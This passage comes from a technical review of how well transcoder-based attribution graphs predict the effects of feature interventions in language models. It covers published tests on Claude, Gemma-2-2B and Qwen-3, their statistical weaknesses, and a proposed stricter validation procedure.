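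The researchers use negative values because setting features to zero often fails to change the model's prediction noticeably. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, even when the features play the expected roles, so they overcompensate. Some features need larger negative values than others. Setting the feature that promotes "A" as the acronym's next letter to −1 times its original value had only a minor effect, but setting it to −5 times had a clear one. The researchers attribute this partly to group size, since the "A" group contained one feature and the "D" group contained six.

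A transcoder feature is never negative on real text, so these interventions put the model in a state that no prompt would produce. They can also make a partial cause look like a complete one. If feature A supplies 6 of feature B's pre-activation of 10, and B's threshold is 1, removing A leaves 4 and B stays active. Reversing A's sign leaves −2 and B becomes inactive. Someone who saw only the second result might conclude that B depends entirely on A.

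Ameisen and colleagues call the validation in their case studies "very coarse". They write that a graph should ideally predict accurately how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature.

### How well graphs predict effects in general

Broader tests leave researchers less room to choose which features to remove. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in each graph, one at a time, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. This test produced the earlier finding that influence predicts the effect of removing a feature better than direct edges or activation do, with direct edges second. Because direct edges ignore longer paths, the result is evidence that the longer paths in a graph carry information about the original model.

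They also tested the effects of features on one another, again on 20 prompts. They patched each feature from its own layer to two layers later, and measured how much each later feature's activation changed relative to its original value. The Spearman correlation between influence and the size of this change was 0.72. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it is 1 when two quantities put all the pairs in the same order. Few pairs had high influence but no effect, or low influence but a large effect.

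This is good evidence for using a graph to find the features that matter. It is weaker evidence for the details:

- Influence has no sign, so the researchers compared it with the absolute size of the change. If a graph's paths implied that one feature promoted another but it actually suppressed it, the pair could still count as a success.
- The correlation combines direct and knock-on effects. Pairs with mostly direct effects, which nearly always agree, may have raised it.
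- Rankings say little about size. Predictions of 1, 2 and 3 for actual effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 10 have a Spearman correlation of 1.

The earlier comparison of the local replacement model with the original model did measure the size of effects. Ameisen and colleagues intervened on both models at a single token position, with attention frozen. They altered an earlier feature, or added a feature's encoder vector or a random direction to the residual stream, and compared how the two models' internal states changed.

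One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. A more detailed breakdown for the largest CLT of the 18-layer model gives similarities of about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the layer and the kind of change. A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If the squared error is measured relative to the squared length of the true change, a prediction of no change at all would have an error of 1. A prediction of exactly the right length, but 37 degrees off, would have an error of

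$$1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

One layer after the change, the error in direction could therefore account for the whole discrepancy. Rescaling the prediction would reduce the error only to $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$.

Over more layers, the direction gradually became less accurate, while the sizes diverged badly. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar directions. Their squared error was lower after one layer, but in the largest per-layer transcoders it then grew slightly faster than in CLTs, perhaps because CLTs have shorter paths.

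Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem at odds with their successful case studies. Part of the explanation may be that the case studies use an easier test. They check whether a group of features becomes stronger or weaker, whereas this experiment compares every component of the change. A prediction can be 50 degrees off overall and still have the right sign for the few features a researcher is watching. The results support trusting a graph for the direction of an effect over a few layers, but not for the size of an effect over many layers.

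### Tests on open models

Hanna and colleagues tested the Dallas example on Gemma-2-2B. They also built a graph for a prompt about Oakland, and this graph contained features for California. On the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original values, using constrained patching on layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. This shows that the state features can determine which capital the model names. But because the strengths were far outside the normal range, the experiment doesn't show how much these features contribute on an ordinary run.

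*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* sets a stricter standard for concluding that a model plans. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to produce earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). For example, a model may represent "Austin" while it reads "The capital of Texas", and this may later cause it to write "Austin". This meets only the first condition, because the model would write "is" in between anyway.

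The paper tested the second condition on Qwen-3 models with 458 descriptions like the earlier one of an accountant, in which the planned word determines the choice between "a" and "an". When a model chose the right article, removing the features for the planned word made that article less likely. When a model did not, multiplying those features by 5 made the right article more likely. Both effects appeared mainly when the right article was "an", the less common article. Multiplying randomly chosen active features did not help, and removing them only occasionally hurt performance.

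The researchers then repeated the interventions while preventing the model's other features from responding. The effects became much weaker, and multiplying the planning features now hurt as often as it helped. So the planned word affects the article largely through intermediate features, such as ones that promote "an", which is consistent with the graphs. Comparing the two versions isolates the effects that pass through other features, which are the part of the prediction that can fail.

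The same comparison can reveal steps missing from a graph. Chinese nouns require particular measure words, much as English uses "loaf" for bread. On ten Chinese sentences, replacing the features for one planned noun with those for another produced the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases. The effect was about half as large with the other features held fixed, so the later MLPs must contribute an intermediate step. But the graphs often had no features that promoted a specific measure word, so the transcoders may have missed that step.

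On rhyming couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model met the first condition for planning, but there was little evidence that it met the second. The graphs contained features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line. When the researchers replaced these with features for another sound, the model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes. But the words leading up to the new rhyme did not make it any easier to reach than the original words did.

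The couplet experiments also showed an effect of features on attention, which no edge in a frozen graph could represent. The researchers strongly suppressed, in the second line, certain features that are active near the end of a line of poetry. All but the smallest model then failed more than 80% of the time to rhyme couplets that they had previously rhymed every time. The researchers suspected that these features direct attention back to the end of the first line. They found the five heads whose attention there fell most when the features were suppressed, and redirected only those heads to the start of the text. This also reduced rhyming, but by 20 to 30 percentage points less than suppressing the features did. The features therefore appear to act partly through attention, which an intervention with frozen attention would not have revealed.

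### Tests with free attention and matched controls

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) ran a larger experiment with free attention. They ran each feature in a graph on several short, related prompts and grouped features that responded in similar ways. To test the groups, they swapped one entity for another. For example, on a prompt about a city in Indiana, they suppressed the Indiana features and amplified the Minnesota features from another graph. They counted a swap as successful if the continuation contained the first token of the new answer, in this case the capital of Minnesota.

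Researchers ran 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B, using prompts about US capitals, book authors, company founders and names of painters. Each prompt had groups of features for three concepts, such as the city, the state and the capital. For each pair, they tried all seven combinations of these groups and searched for a better intervention strength if the default failed.

For comparison, they changed random sets of features from outside the relevant groups, with the same number of features in each layer. For each pair, they used three random sets and searched for the best strength in a similar way.

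| Subject | Pairs | All three groups at the default strength | Best combination and strength for each pair | Best random set and strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US capitals | 2,450 | 31.5% | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Books | 90 | 5.6% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Products | 132 | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Paintings | 90 | 3.3% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The 73% success rate on state swaps depends heavily on the search, so it overstates how often a single fixed procedure works. A large part of the gain comes from leaving out the city features, which made the swaps less reliable. Using only the state and capital features at the default strength succeeded on 43.6% of the state pairs. But the search cannot explain the gap between the labeled features and the random ones. The random sets had three attempts instead of seven, but with a success rate of 0.7%, a few more would have made little difference.

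Birardi and Paulo also tried swapping features with the same total influence, regardless of their labels. These swaps succeeded on 4.2% of the state pairs and 4.4% of the book pairs. This is consistent with the finding that influence predicts the effect of removing a feature. Influence indicates how much the output depends on a feature, but a successful swap also requires features that carry the right concept.

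For three of the four subjects, the random sets suppressed the original answer more than the labeled features did, but they did not steer the model toward the new one. Any large enough disturbance can suppress the original answer, so a test that measures only this suppression gives weak evidence that a researcher has found the right mechanism.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* builds one graph for the next token and another for the score of a linear probe that detects a concept, then removes the features that appear in only one of them. In a test of toxicity on Gemma-2-2B, removing the token-only features changed the next token on every prompt but barely moved the probe's score, from 102.5 to 101.8. Removing the probe-only features lowered the score to 41.3 without changing any next token. Each removal acts as a control for the other, because general damage to the model would probably have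 affected both the next token and the score. The separation was less clean for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only features changed a quarter of the next tokens in Gemma-2-2B, and in Llama-3.2-1B it left the probe's score unchanged.

Birardi and Paulo's swaps test the labels on the nodes more than the weights on the edges. The swaps show that the features labeled "Minnesota" can make the model answer as if the city were in Minnesota, but Birardi and Paulo do not compare the size of the change with the graph's prediction. They also add scaled decoder vectors to the residual stream at later layers, which can count an effect twice. All the prompts require two-step factual recall. The graphs froze attention but the swaps did not, and the researchers suggest that this difference may explain some of the failures.

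### A stricter check

Published tests already contain most of the parts of a stricter check, but none of those above combines them all.

| Requirement | What it prevents | A test that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the layers and strength beforehand | Choosing the setting that gives the best result | Ameisen and colleagues, effects between features |
| Let attention change | Repeating the graph's own omission | Birardi and Paulo |
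| Use matched control features | Mistaking general damage for a specific effect | Birardi and Paulo |
| Compare predicted and observed sizes | Accepting a good ranking with the wrong sizes | Ameisen and colleagues, changes to both models |

Before running the original model, the researcher would write down the prediction, the intervention strength and the patching range. To get the prediction, they would remove a feature from the local replacement model and run it again, which gives a signed number for every later feature and logit and allows silent features to become active. They would set the strength to zero, because an edge weight most directly describes the effect of removing a feature. They would use one rule to set the patching range for every feature, such as its own layer and the next two.

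The sample should include both weak and strong edges, since testing only the strongest can't reveal effects the graph missed. The controls should match the chosen features in number, layer and the size of their outputs. Otherwise, the chosen features might seem important only because removing them disturbs the model more than removing the controls does.

The original model would then run twice for each feature, once with frozen attention and once with free attention. If the prediction holds only with frozen attention, changes in attention account for the failure. If it fails in both runs, the error has another source, such as the transcoder or the frozen normalization denominators.

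Finally, the researcher would compare the sizes of the predicted and actual effects. Suppose the graph predicts that removing each of three features will lower a logit by 2, 4 and 6 respectively, and the actual falls are 1, 2 and 3. The ranking and the ordinary correlation are both perfect, but the squared errors add up to $1 + 4 + 9 = 14$, which is also the sum of the squares of the actual effects. By that measure, the graph does no better than a prediction of no change.
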